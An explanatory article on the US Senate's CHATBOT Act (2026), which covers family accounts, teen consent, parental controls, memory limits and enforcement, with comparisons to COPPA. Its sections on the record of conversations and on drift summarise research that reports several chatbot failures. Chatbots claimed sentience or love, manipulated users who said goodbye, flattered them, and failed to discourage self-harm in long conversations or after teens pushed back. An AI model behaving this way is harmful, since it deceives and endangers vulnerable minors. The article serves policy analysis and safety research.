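# The CHATBOT Act: a US Senate bill on parental controls for AI chatbots

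## What the CHATBOT Act is and the law it builds on

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) is a US Senate bill that would give parents control over how their children use AI chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that hold open-ended conversations in ordinary language. Senator Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) introduced it on April 28, 2026 with Brian Schatz (Democrat, Hawaii), John Curtis (Republican, Utah) and Adam Schiff (Democrat, California). Under the bill, children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account" managed by a parent. Teens (ages 13 to 17) could have their own accounts, but only after a parent agreed. Through a family account, a parent could read the conversations, limit the time spent on them, and turn off notifications and purchases. Companies could not use a minor's personal data to target advertising. These rules would apply only when a company knows that the user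 is a minor.

CHATBOT stands for Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would also have the National Science Foundation study how chatbots affect minors' relationships and social needs. The foundation would have two years to conduct the study but only one year to report the findings. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report on how many parents adopt family accounts and whether the accounts work. Companies would have a year after enactment before the law took effect.

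### The sponsors and their aim

Cruz chairs the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which received the bill, and Senator John Curtis is a member. The Axios article *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* named Cruz and Schatz as the bill's leaders and the other two senators as co-sponsors.

In the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement of the bill, *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, the sponsors say they want to put "parents, not Big Tech, in charge" of how minors interact with chatbots. Cruz complained that the rapid development of chatbots had left many parents "in the dark". Schatz wanted better tools for parents too, but he also wanted to hold AI companies accountable, and he pointed to reports of chatbots encouraging children to hurt themselves.

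Committee staff told Axios that they also wanted a law that courts would not strike down under the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Courts have struck down many state laws on children's online safety on those grounds.

### COPPA, the 1998 law

The CHATBOT Act bases its parental consent process on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998. COPPA covers commercial websites, apps and connected devices aimed at children under 13. It also covers general-audience services once they have "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

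COPPA governs how companies handle children's personal information. A company it covers must tell a parent what information it wants to collect from the child, and must get the parent's verifiable consent before collecting any of it, with a few narrow exceptions. A regulation that has applied since April 2000 sets out the detailed duties, and its current text is in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, 2013). A company must keep the information secure and delete it once it is no longer needed. It may not make a child provide more information than an activity reasonably requires. Parents can ask to see what the company has collected, have it deleted and forbid any further collection.

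The regulation defines personal information broadly. The definition includes names, addresses, photographs, recordings of a child's voice, and the identifying numbers that a website stores in a browser to recognize a returning visitor. It also includes anything children tell the service about themselves or their parents, if the company combines it with one of those identifiers. On a plain reading, that covers much of what a child types into a chatbot while logged in. A parent of a ten-year-old therefore already has some right to see what a chatbot company has stored, but has to ask for it.

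COPPA gives parents no say over a child's conversation with a chatbot, and once a parent has consented to data collection, the law has little bearing on what the chatbot writes back. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explain in their guidance that Congress did not design COPPA to keep children away from particular kinds of content. The law also does not limit how long a child may spend on a service.

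Protection also ends when a child turns 13. According to the same guidance, Congress chose to cover only younger children because they are particularly vulnerable to marketers and may not understand the privacy risks. In *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood* (2022), Lee Peeler, a former associate director of the FTC who helped write the law, cited advertising research that found children aged 8 to 12 could tell advertisements from other content. The age limit came out of a debate about marketing several years before Facebook existed, when nobody was asking at what age a person can safely confide in a machine.

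### How a parent proves consent

Verifiable parental consent is more than a ticked box. The FTC does not prescribe a method, but the company must choose one that is reasonably designed, given the available technology, to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. The regulation lists methods that meet this test. A parent can:

- sign a form and return it by post, fax or scan;
- make a payment with a credit or debit card, or another system that notifies the account holder of each transaction;
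- speak to trained staff on a toll-free telephone line or by video;
- supply a government-issued identity document, which the company checks against a database and then promptly deletes;
- answer multiple-choice questions too hard for a child of 12 in the same household;
- submit a photo identity document together with a picture of the parent's face, which software compares and a trained person confirms.

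Companies that do not disclose the child's information to others may use a less demanding method. They may ask for consent by email or text message, then confirm it with one more step, such as a second message or a telephone call. Companies may also ask the FTC to approve new methods.

These checks do not verify that the adult is the child's parent. A credit card shows only that someone holds a card, and a driving license shows only that someone is an adult, so an older sibling or a family friend could pass. FTC staff have said that a company that gives proper notice and uses the card or identity method correctly has met its obligation, and need not collect further evidence that the adult is the parent. The system rests on the assumption that few adults will impersonate a parent.

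The checks are also a nuisance for real parents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of Play* (2021), a discussion draft from a Washington think tank that consulted parents, companies and academics, listed cost, inconvenience, accessibility, and privacy and security worries among the sources of friction. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) later wrote that requests for consent tend to arrive when the child wants to play with friends right away and the parent is cooking, driving or at work. Many parents do not know what verifiable consent is or why a company wants their card number.

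### Why so many services bar children under 13

Most websites, apps and social media platforms comply by stating that users must be at least 13, which is simpler than building a consent process.

The law allows a service for a general audience to turn away children under 13, although a service aimed at children may not. A general-audience service has no duty to investigate anyone's age. The FTC treats a company as having actual knowledge that a user is a child if it asks for a date of birth or school grade and the answer indicates that the user is under 13. But if the company asks neutrally and a ten-year-old enters a false birth year, the company may rely on that answer until it learns otherwise, for example from a worried parent. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's staff guidance, so a company that admits children and mishandles parental consent takes on a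 risk that a company with a minimum age mostly avoids.

A child who lies about his age gets into the service without COPPA's protections, and no company has to tell his parents, even though the law is meant to put parents in control.

Companies that did want to check ages risked breaking the rule, because a face scan or an identity number is itself personal information, and they might collect it from a child without a parent's consent. In late February 2026, the FTC announced that it would not act against certain operators that collect personal information without consent to determine a user's age (Fortune, 2026). The FTC said in its statement that it wanted to encourage robust age checks.

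### What the Act would add

The CHATBOT Act would extend the parental consent requirement to teens and apply it to opening a chatbot account, using COPPA's definition of verifiable consent. It would also add controls over use that COPPA lacks, including time limits, limits on chatbot memory (the earlier messages and personal data a chatbot uses to write later replies), and a full record of the minor's conversations.

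COPPA would stay in force. But a chatbot company could no longer avoid obtaining consent by setting a minimum age of 13, because it would need consent for every user it knew to be 13 to 17. It would have to build a consent process or turn away everyone under 18, which the bill as introduced doesn't prohibit. Whether the consent requirement applied would depend on whether the company "knows" a user's age. The bill's test for this is broader than COPPA's rule for general-audience services because it includes knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply.

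### Who would enforce it

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, investigates unfair and deceptive business practices and sues companies over them. It wrote the COPPA regulation, and most of its cases under that regulation are against companies that collected children's data without proper notice or consent.

The bill would give the FTC the same kind of power over chatbot accounts. As under COPPA, a violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices and could lead to civil penalties. The FTC weighs how serious the conduct was, how many children it affected and whether the company has offended before. Some companies have paid millions of dollars and others nothing. Unlike COPPA, the bill as introduced does not instruct the FTC to write detailed regulations, so companies would have to work largely from the text of the Act.

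State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, though not while the FTC had a case pending against the same company for the same violation. They could enforce the sections on family accounts and teens' consent, but the bill leaves the ban on targeted advertising to the FTC. Families could not sue under the Act because it includes no private right of action, as Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call noted in *Family accounts would be mandated for kids in chatbots bill*. A parent whose child was harmed could file a complaint, but the FTC does not settle individual disputes, and the agency or the state would decide whether to take up the matter.

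### The road from bill to law

A Senate bill goes first to the committee that deals with its subject. The committee can amend it, often by adopting a substitute, a new text that replaces the entire bill. If a majority of the committee approves, the bill goes to the full Senate, or "the floor". Uncontroversial bills often pass there by unanimous consent, which means no senator objects. The House of Representatives must then pass the same text. If it passes a different one, the two chambers must settle their differences before the bill can go to the president, who can sign or veto it.

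Even a bill with broad support can wait months between steps. Another Commerce Committee bill, listed on the tracking site LegiList, won the committee's approval in October 2025, reached the Senate's calendar in February 2026 and passed the Senate at the end of April. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, and its sponsors must start again.

The Senate Commerce Committee voted on August 5, 2026, to send an amended version of the CHATBOT Act to the full Senate, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

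### A different bill: the CHAT Act

The CHATBOT Act is easily confused with the CHAT Act, a separate bill that went to the same committee seven months earlier. Senator Jon Husted, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the CHAT Act (S. 2714), short for the Children Harmed by AI Technology Act, on September 4, 2025.

Both bills involve parental consent, but they cover different chatbots. Husted's *CHAT Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) covers only companion chatbots, whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, while Cruz's CHATBOT Act covers chatbots for open-ended conversation in general. The CHAT Act would make companies verify the age of every user, including adults, and freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. The CHATBOT Act expressly does not require age verification. The CHAT Act would also require companies to alert the parent immediately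 if a minor expressed suicidal thoughts, and to block minors from companion chatbots that engage in sexually explicit communication. The CHATBOT Act as introduced had no comparable duties.

On July 29, 2026, a week before the committee voted on the CHATBOT Act, Husted and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced a revised version of Husted's bill, the CHAT Act 2.0. According to Husted's *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), the new version has separate tiers of safeguards for educational, companion and health chatbots and retains a requirement to establish users' ages.

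## Which chatbots are covered and how minors would get accounts

As introduced in April 2026, the CHATBOT Act covers only websites and apps whose primary function is to provide an AI chatbot, as the bill defines that term. The Senate Commerce Committee adopted a substitute version on August 5, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, so some of the April wording has changed.

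### What counts as a chatbot

In the U.S. Senate's official text, an AI chatbot is artificial intelligence that accepts a user's input and holds interactive conversations in an open-ended way. The conversation can be in ordinary language or "multimodal", which means it can also involve images or sound. The bill excludes programs whose outputs are:

- predetermined or scripted, such as a menu of stock replies;
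- limited to "contextualized replies" or to a narrow, specified purpose (the bill's examples are customer service, the operations of a business, productivity and analysis of source material, internal research and technical assistance);
- limited to an educational product or service that mainly provides information, experience, training or instruction.

The word "limited" means that the Act excludes an airline's bot that only rebooks flights but covers a general chatbot that can help rebook a flight and then talk about a breakup, because customer service is only one of the general chatbot's uses.

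The bill does not define "contextualized replies", a phrase in the second exclusion, and almost every chatbot reply depends on the context of the conversation. Because the word "or" separates the phrase from the narrow-purpose test, a company could argue that contextualized replies alone exempt its product. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the Act with almost nothing to regulate. Other bills are tighter on this point. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a comparison of state and federal bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that most definitions of this kind exclude systems limited to contextualized replies on narrow topics.

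The broadest definitions in the comparison cover anything that simulates conversation, which may include old customer-service menus. At the narrow end, bills in Utah and Nebraska cover only chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to be used by minors, and have at least a million monthly users. The CHATBOT Act's definition falls between these. It has no minimum number of users, so a start-up with a few hundred customers would have the same duties as OpenAI.

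### The primary function test

The Act applies to a "covered entity", which it defines as any public-facing website, online service or app whose primary function is to provide an AI chatbot to users. A chatbot that a firm runs only for its employees is not public-facing, and one that a school offers only to its pupils may not be either.

ChatGPT passes both tests. It converses on almost any subject, and conversation is the main purpose of its website and app. Adding a study mode would not make it an educational product, because outside that mode it would still answer questions about anything.

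The Act would also cover a companion app, where the user has a relationship with an artificial friend or partner. A possible argument by the owner that companionship is a narrow, specified purpose seems weak, because the bill's examples are all practical tasks and a companion can talk about whatever the user likes.

A tutoring app that teaches algebra and declines to discuss much else is probably exempt, because its outputs are limited to an educational service. The exemption is less certain for a tutoring app that also chats with pupils about their friends. Its outputs must be "limited to" the educational product, but the product need only "primarily" provide instruction, and the bill does not specify how much other conversation is allowed.

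The April text would probably not cover a chatbot built into a search engine or social network, because the site's primary function is something else, even though the chatbot may be as capable as ChatGPT. If the same company also offered the chatbot as a separate app, the Act would cover that app. A 14-year-old would then need a parent's consent to open an account on the app, but could talk to the same chatbot through the social network without that consent. The FTC might respond that the built-in chatbot is itself an "online service". The bill gives no guidance on how to distinguish one service from another.

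Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), another Senate bill on chatbots and minors, has no such gap because it covers anyone who owns or operates a chatbot or otherwise makes one available to users, whatever else the website does.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, wrote to the committee two days before the August vote. According to CCIA (2026), recent revisions had removed the primary function test, so the bill might now cover assistants that are one feature among many on a larger platform. The group also complained that the definition of a chatbot could cover customer-service bots and productivity tools. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the April text, which excludes both when they are confined to those purposes. It is stronger for office software that includes a general-purpose assistant, which would lose its main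 protection from the bill without the primary function test.

CCIA wanted the Act to cover only systems designed and marketed for sustained social or emotional relationships. That definition would still cover companion apps but would probably exclude ChatGPT.

### When a company "knows" a user's age

The duties toward minors apply only when a covered entity knows that someone is a child or teen. Section 2 defines knowing as "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". COPPA already uses the actual knowledge test for general-audience services. Implied knowledge covers a company that should have known from other evidence, even though no user or parent told it.

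Under Section 7, the FTC and state attorneys general must judge this based on competent and reliable evidence, taking into account all the circumstances and whether a reasonable and prudent person would have known the individual's age group.

Suppose a 10-year-old signs up as a 25-year-old, then asks for help with a fourth-grade spelling list and mentions turning 11 in March. COPPA would let the company rely on the false birth year. Under the Act, the FTC could argue that the conversations revealed the user was a child, and the company could reply that no employee had read them. The bill doesn't list the signals that count as evidence or settle whether a company "knows" something that only its computers have processed. eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026) identified self-reported age as a compliance problem and suggested that companies may need clearer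 records of how their systems detect signs of a user's age.

CCIA also feared that regulators might rely on aggregate information, such as a survey showing that many of an app's users are teenagers. Section 7 makes that harder because the test is whether the company would have known that "the individual" was a child or teen. But regulators must consider all the circumstances, which could include a survey.

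Under the same section, the Act does not require a company to install an age gate, verify ages, or collect age data beyond what it already collects in the normal course of business. A company that chooses to collect more in order to comply may use the extra data only for that purpose and may not keep it longer than necessary. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Josh Hawley, would require chatbots to verify ages. CCIA and EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) expect that companies would check ages under the CHATBOT Act anyway, to protect themselves from liability.

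### A 10-year-old who wants an account

If a 10-year-old enters her real birth date on a sign-up page, the company knows she is a child and must require a family account before she can use the chatbot. Before anyone creates the account, the company must give her parent clear information about the controls and how to manage them. Every control starts at its most protective setting, which the parent can then change.

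EFF points out that parents of children under 13 could not consent to an ordinary account instead. The company could also refuse to give the child an account. According to EFF, ChatGPT does not accept users under 13, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18 for Claude.

The bill gives little detail on how a child's parent gives permission. In their one-page summary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), the sponsors describe notice and verifiable parental consent as requirements for every minor's account. But the consent procedure in section 4 covers only teens. Section 3, which covers children, requires a family account and, read literally, has the child "create and maintain" it. COPPA fills most of this gap, because a company that opens an account for a 10-year-old will collect her personal information and so needs a parent's verifiable consent anyway.

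The bill also has no procedure for when she turns 13. The family account requirement would end, and the teen rule applies before someone creates an account, which she would already have done. On a plain reading, no one would have to ask her parent for consent again, and the company would have to decide what to do with the parent's controls.

### A 15-year-old who wants an account

A 15-year-old could have an account of his own. If he gave his real age, the sign-up would go like this:

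1. The company notifies a parent directly that he is trying to open an account. It would presumably have to ask him for the parent's contact details, since the bill does not provide another way to find them.
2. The company asks the parent for verifiable consent, as COPPA defines it. While doing so, it must also offer the parent a family account.
3. If the parent refuses or never answers, the company may not let him create the account.
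4. If the parent agrees but declines the family account, he gets an ordinary account with certain settings locked at their most protective level. They cover time limits, rewards, notifications, purchases, unprompted messages and reminders that the chatbot is not a person.
5. If the parent agrees and chooses a family account, the parent can adjust those settings. A parent who declines at first can create a family account later and unlock them.

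The lock in step 4 does not cover chatbot memory, which a different part of the bill addresses. A parent who wanted to limit what the chatbot remembered about the boy would need a family account. Any company that accepted teens would have to build family accounts, even if it turned away every child under 13 and few parents of teens wanted them.

As under COPPA, the company only has to make reasonable efforts to verify that the consenting adult is the boy's parent. The Act does not require it to demand a government ID from the teen or the parent.

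The company must give parents a way to revoke consent later. Once a parent does so, the company must "suspend, delete, or otherwise disable" the account. The company chooses which of these to do. The bill sets no deadline for this and does not require the company to warn the teen.

Revoking consent also would not guarantee that the conversations are deleted. The Act requires a company to delete personal data when it closes an account that already existed on the effective date, but not when a parent revokes consent for a newer one. COPPA's deletion rights cover only children under 13, so a company could suspend a 15-year-old's newer account and keep years of chats.

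### A 16-year-old who already has an account

The rules are harsher for teens who already use a chatbot when the law takes effect. For example, if a 16-year-old has an account under her real age and her parent has not given verifiable consent by the effective date, the company must terminate the account. The same applies to a known child without a family account.

The company would have the year between enactment and the effective date to contact parents, but the bill does not require it to contact them or to warn the girl that her account will soon close. She could open a new account afterward through the same procedure as the 15-year-old, but it would not include her old conversations.

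When the company closes her account, it must immediately delete all personal data it collected from her, including anything her parent supplied. It may keep a record of the closure and the minimum information it needs to show compliance. For 90 days after the closure, she or her parent can ask for a copy of the data. The company must supply it in a readable form and in a format another computer system can process, to the extent technically feasible and unless a licensing agreement prevents it.

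These two duties appear to conflict, because a company cannot provide a copy of data it has already deleted. CCIA warned the committee that complying with both might be impossible. The bill makes the deletion duty "subject to" the right to a copy, so a court would probably allow the company to keep the data until the 90 days had passed. But the text could also mean that a company must keep every closed account's data for the full 90 days in case someone asks for it, which would defeat the purpose of immediate deletion. The rule would be clearer if it required deletion at the end of the 90 days.

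A teen who lied about her age would keep her account unless the company knew or should have known the truth. If a 14-year-old signed up with a false birth year after the law took effect and the company discovered it a month later, neither the consent rule nor the termination rule would apply. The consent rule applies before an account exists, and the termination rule covers only accounts that existed on the effective date. A 10-year-old in the same position would need a family account to continue, because the child rule covers access as well as sign-up.

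### Using a chatbot without logging in

The rules for children and teens would also differ from each other on a chatbot that answers questions without a login. Any "individual" whom the company knows to be under 13 would need a family account to get access. If a visitor who has not logged in types that he is nine, the company would arguably have to stop the conversation until he has a family account.

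The teen rule applies only when someone creates an account or profile. A 15-year-old could use the logged-out version without any notice to a parent, even if the company knew his age. He would have no locked settings and no parent reading his chats. The ban on targeted advertising would not protect him either, because it covers the data of a "user", which the bill defines as someone who registers an account or creates a profile. He would probably lose his conversations between visits, which would reduce some of the risks of long-term use. But a parent's refusal to consent would not keep him off the chatbot, though the parent might reasonably have expected it to.

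A service that offered no accounts might fall outside the Act. The Act covers only entities that provide a chatbot to "users", and a service without accounts has no users as the bill defines them. Large companies are unlikely to take this route because they could not easily offer paid subscriptions or remember their customers without accounts, but a small companion site might.

### Penalties and lawsuits

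The Act would carry the same maximum civil penalty as COPPA, which is $53,088 per violation according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). The maximum normally rises with inflation every January, so it would probably be higher by the time the Act took effect. The White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustments because a government shutdown had prevented the release of price data for October 2025, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

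The bill does not define what counts as one violation. If each account counted separately, a company that opened 1,000 teen accounts without consent would face a maximum penalty of about $53 million. Actual penalties could be far lower. National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) notes that the maximum is what the FTC can seek in litigation. A court then decides the amount, according to a law firm's analysis on JD Supra.

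The FTC would also have to show that the company knew the user was a minor. To win a civil penalty, the FTC Act also requires it to show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. A company could defend itself by arguing that it had misread an unclear passage of the bill in good faith.

State attorneys general could sue in federal court, but only to enforce sections 3 and 4. They could ask the court to stop a violation, order compliance or award compensation to residents. The parental controls are in section 5, but sections 3 and 4 require family accounts that meet section 5's standards, so a state could probably still sue over an account with missing controls. An attorney general would normally have to notify the FTC before suing, and the FTC could join the case.

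Families could not sue under the Act, so they could receive money under it only if the government won compensation on their behalf. CCIA asked the committee to narrow enforcement further by leaving it to the FTC alone, requiring proof of actual harm to a consumer, and giving companies a chance to fix violations before any case began. The April text has none of these limits.

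## What a family account would let parents see and control

Under Section 5 of the Senate's April text, a family account would have to let a parent adjust how the minor uses the chatbot, limit what it remembers, read the conversations, and get alerts when the minor tries to get around the settings.

The list does not include a topic filter, and the Act would not require companies to build one. If a company already had one, the parent would probably control it, because the parent determines the account's "privacy and account settings". Otherwise, a parent might be able to turn off a companion app's badges but have no way to stop it from playing a romantic partner.

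### Settings that limit use

Under section 5(a)(1), a parent could:

- limit the time the minor spends on the chatbot;
- turn off badges and other rewards for frequent or long use;
- turn off notifications and push alerts;
- block payments made while using the chatbot;
- stop the chatbot from producing anything that is not a response to a user;
- require a label saying that the chatbot is not a person, and choose how often it appears.

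In their U.S. Senate summary, the sponsors argue that rewards, nudges and notifications can keep children "hooked on conversations", and that companies may encourage minors to spend money inside the chatbot. For example, a badge for chatting 30 days in a row gives a child a reason to open the app when she has nothing to ask, and a push alert can bring her back after she has put the phone down. The time limit applies whatever the cause of a long session, but the bill does not specify whether it is per day, per week or per conversation.

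The setting on unprompted messages would apply when a chatbot writes first, for example to tell a lonely teenager that it has missed him. It would not apply when he types goodbye and the chatbot pleads with him to stay, because that message responds to his input. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, cites research that found companion apps using emotional manipulation when users say goodbye.

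The label must state that the chatbot is artificial intelligence and not a natural person, and that AI generates its output. It stays on the screen until the user dismisses it or leaves. In the chat logs, every participant had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its sentience or abilities, and others in which it professed romantic love or close friendship. Conversations with such claims were twice as long as those without. The claims may have kept people talking, but a longer conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to make one. A label would contradict these claims without preventing them, since the Act has no rule against a chatbot professing love after the label appears.

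### The record of conversations

A family account must give the parent a full record of the minor's conversations and activity. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*, in Tech Policy Press, links this requirement to the testimony of Megan Garcia, who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's death. She had believed he was using "something like a video game".

A full record can be very long. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 US college students. The average student sent 90 messages, and the average conversation ran to about 34,000 tokens (word fragments). At that rate, a parent would have roughly 25,000 words to read every two weeks.

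The Act also requires features that help a parent "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" what the record contains. It does not define "at scale", so a search box, a weekly summary by topic or a list of flagged conversations might all qualify. A summary would save the parent time, but the parent would depend on the software to identify any important messages. A family could not choose an account that showed the parent only summaries, because every family account must include the full record. The bill does not specify how long the company must keep that record or expressly require anyone to tell the minor that a parent can read it.

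Companies would have to offer parents alerts about attempts to bypass, disable or violate the settings in section 5(a)(1), such as a child trying to keep chatting after his time runs out. If he opened a second account with a false birth date, or moved to another company's chatbot, the first company might never find out. Companies would not have to offer alerts about what a child writes, even if he says he wants to die.

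### The memory limit

A language model writes each reply from text that the chatbot's software sends it: the company's instructions, the conversation so far and often some stored notes about the user. The model itself does not remember earlier messages. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep information about users from one session to the next, and that assistants increasingly insert it as text at the start of a new conversation.

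Section 5(a)(2) would let a parent limit how long a chatbot may draw on a minor's messages and personal data, measured either in time or in number of inputs. The company would then have to delete them from the chatbot's memory. If a parent chose 50 inputs, the text seems to allow the company either to delete each message once the minor had sent 50 more, or to erase everything after every 50th message. The first method would always leave the chatbot with the recent part of the conversation, while the second could erase the conversation when the minor was halfway through an essay.

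The limit covers the minor's messages and personal data but does not mention the chatbot's replies, which often repeat what the minor told it. It also does little for the minor's privacy, because the company would delete the messages from the chatbot's memory but would still need to keep them for parents to read.

The bill would require companies to offer parents several preset tiers that balance protection against the chatbot's effectiveness. The sponsors' summary describes the time and memory limits as having no impact on how the chatbot functions, but if that were true, the tiers would have no tradeoff to balance.

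### Do chatbots drift in long conversations?

The sponsors want these limits because they believe long conversations increase the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot stops following its own rules. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already acknowledged that the company's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages.

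One possible explanation is that the company's instructions have less influence as the conversation grows and later text competes with them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes this explanation from earlier research.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, measured how conversation length affects chatbot replies. They took real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply. When the models were given 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate at which they failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages made delusional replies and claims of love or friendship a few percentage points more common, but had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harmful acts. The researchers had selected harmful conversations, and most of the earlier replies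 came from an older model, GPT-4o. A newer model's replies might worsen less in a conversation it had conducted itself from the start.

Many failures happen much sooner. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested three models, all since superseded, in conversations of up to 20 turns with simulated patients. On average, a model first overstepped a boundary at about turn 9 when the patient followed a script, and before turn 5 when the patient adapted to its replies. The most common breach was an absolute promise, such as telling a patient that he would definitely be fine.

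A teenager's behavior also affects how often chatbots fail. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teens and 18 chatbots, none longer than 20 exchanges. The study copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot refused a request, then continued one copy with a teen who accepted the refusal and another with a teen who pushed back. Pushing back raised failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points. Conversation length cannot explain the difference, because the copies were identical up to the teen's reply.

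The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of three models to measure how far their replies moved from the usual character of a helpful assistant. The models hardly drifted when they helped with coding or writing, but they drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted how far a model was from that character better than the model's earlier position did. A teen who spends three hours on algebra may therefore see less drift than one who spends 20 minutes confiding in the chatbot.

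For younger children, a worse reply may be unhelpful rather than harmful. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, simulated children aged 7 to 11 asking five questions in a row. The quality of the replies often fell, especially in weaker models, mainly because the models refused more often and gave less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase.

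These results support limiting very long conversations, but they don't establish what the limit should be. Every failure that Cheng and Mock found could still occur under a limit of 100 inputs. A limit short enough to prevent those failures would make the chatbot a poor tutor and still wouldn't remove the teen's latest message. None of these studies tested a memory limit set by a parent.

The company's instructions to the chatbot may matter more. When Mock and colleagues told the chatbots that the user was a teen and instructed them to prioritize safety, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. The Act does not require companies to give chatbots such instructions.

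Another reason to limit what a chatbot remembers between conversations is that memory may bias its answers. Jain and colleagues found that giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a memory profile of the user made it 45% more likely to be overly agreeable when it gave personal advice. The newer GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases where stored beliefs might bias an answer, and found a median failure rate of 97%. They had searched for cases that would cause failures, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

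Memory can also protect a user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", temporary notes about earlier signs of serious danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In the company's tests spanning several conversations, its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. Suppose a girl writes on Monday about ending her life, then asks on Thursday about the dose of a painkiller. With a one-day memory limit, the chatbot might treat the second message as only a question about medicine. The bill has no exception for safety notes, so a company might have to delete them too.

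### The "most protective" default

The bill starts the controls in a family account at "the most protective level of control", which for memory is the most protective preset tier. In an ordinary teen account, the section 5(a)(1) settings stay locked at that level.

For a 15-year-old, the two accounts would compare as follows:

| Feature | Ordinary teen account | Family account |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Locked at the most protective option | Starts there; the parent can change it |
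| Rewards, notifications, payments and unprompted messages | Off and locked | Off until the parent turns them on |
| "Not a person" label | On and locked | On; the parent can change how often it appears |
| Chatbot memory | The company decides | Starts at the most protective tier; the parent can change it |
| Parent's access to chats | None required | Full record and analysis tools |
| Alerts about attempts to bypass settings | None required | Available to the parent |

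Suppose a boy has an ordinary account with a locked limit of 30 minutes a day, and he wants two hours to study for a chemistry test. His father agrees, but can raise the limit only by creating a family account, which also gives him access to his son's conversations. He could choose not to read them, but the Act doesn't provide an account that lets a parent adjust the time limit without also having access to the conversations.

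The 30 minutes in this example is a guess, because the bill does not define "most protective" for a time limit. Taken literally, it might mean zero minutes, but then the father would have consented to an account his son could never use. A court would probably look for a more workable meaning, such as the strictest option the company offers. The company would then decide the number. One company might make 20 minutes its shortest option, while another that wanted to keep its teenage users might choose four hours. The FTC could argue that four hours is hardly protective, but the bill contains no figure for it to cite. It is also unclear what "most protective" means for the label. Showing it after every reply might qualify, though a teen would soon learn to dismiss it without reading.

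The sponsors' summary lists memory limits among the safeguards and states that the safeguards would be locked for teens without a family account, but the bill's lock does not cover memory.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* that the Act would lock default settings at their "most restrictive" levels. That is accurate for ordinary teen accounts, but parents with family accounts could change the settings. The bill uses the word "protective", which can mean something different. For example, the shortest memory is the most restrictive setting, but it might not be the most protective for the girl who asked about painkillers.

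### The advertising ban

Section 6 bans targeted advertising on ordinary teen accounts as well as family accounts, and a parent cannot waive the ban. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, some AI companies have used targeted advertising, along with rewards and notifications, to keep adolescents engaged longer.

The definition covers advertising and "any other effort to market a product or service" based on a minor's personal data. It could therefore include a paid recommendation in a chatbot's reply, or a pitch for the company's own premium plan, if either was based on the minor's earlier conversations.

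The Act would still permit advertising that responds to the minor's most recent prompt and contextual advertising that does not vary with personal data. Companies could also process data to measure how advertisements perform and show age-appropriate advertisements chosen using only the user's age.

The exception for the latest prompt is broad, because a minor's latest message can be as revealing as anything in a stored profile. If a 14-year-old asked which running shoes suit wide feet, the company could show her a shoe ad with the answer. It could not use that question to choose an ad the next day, when she asked for help with French. But if she typed that she hated her body and wanted to lose weight quickly, the Act would not stop the company from advertising a diet product beside the reply.

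### The two reports

Section 10 requires the National Science Foundation's study to cover the use of chatbots for companionship and its effects on minors' mental health and real-world social life. The study must also examine how common excessively affirming replies are, how they affect minors, and how chatbot design contributes.

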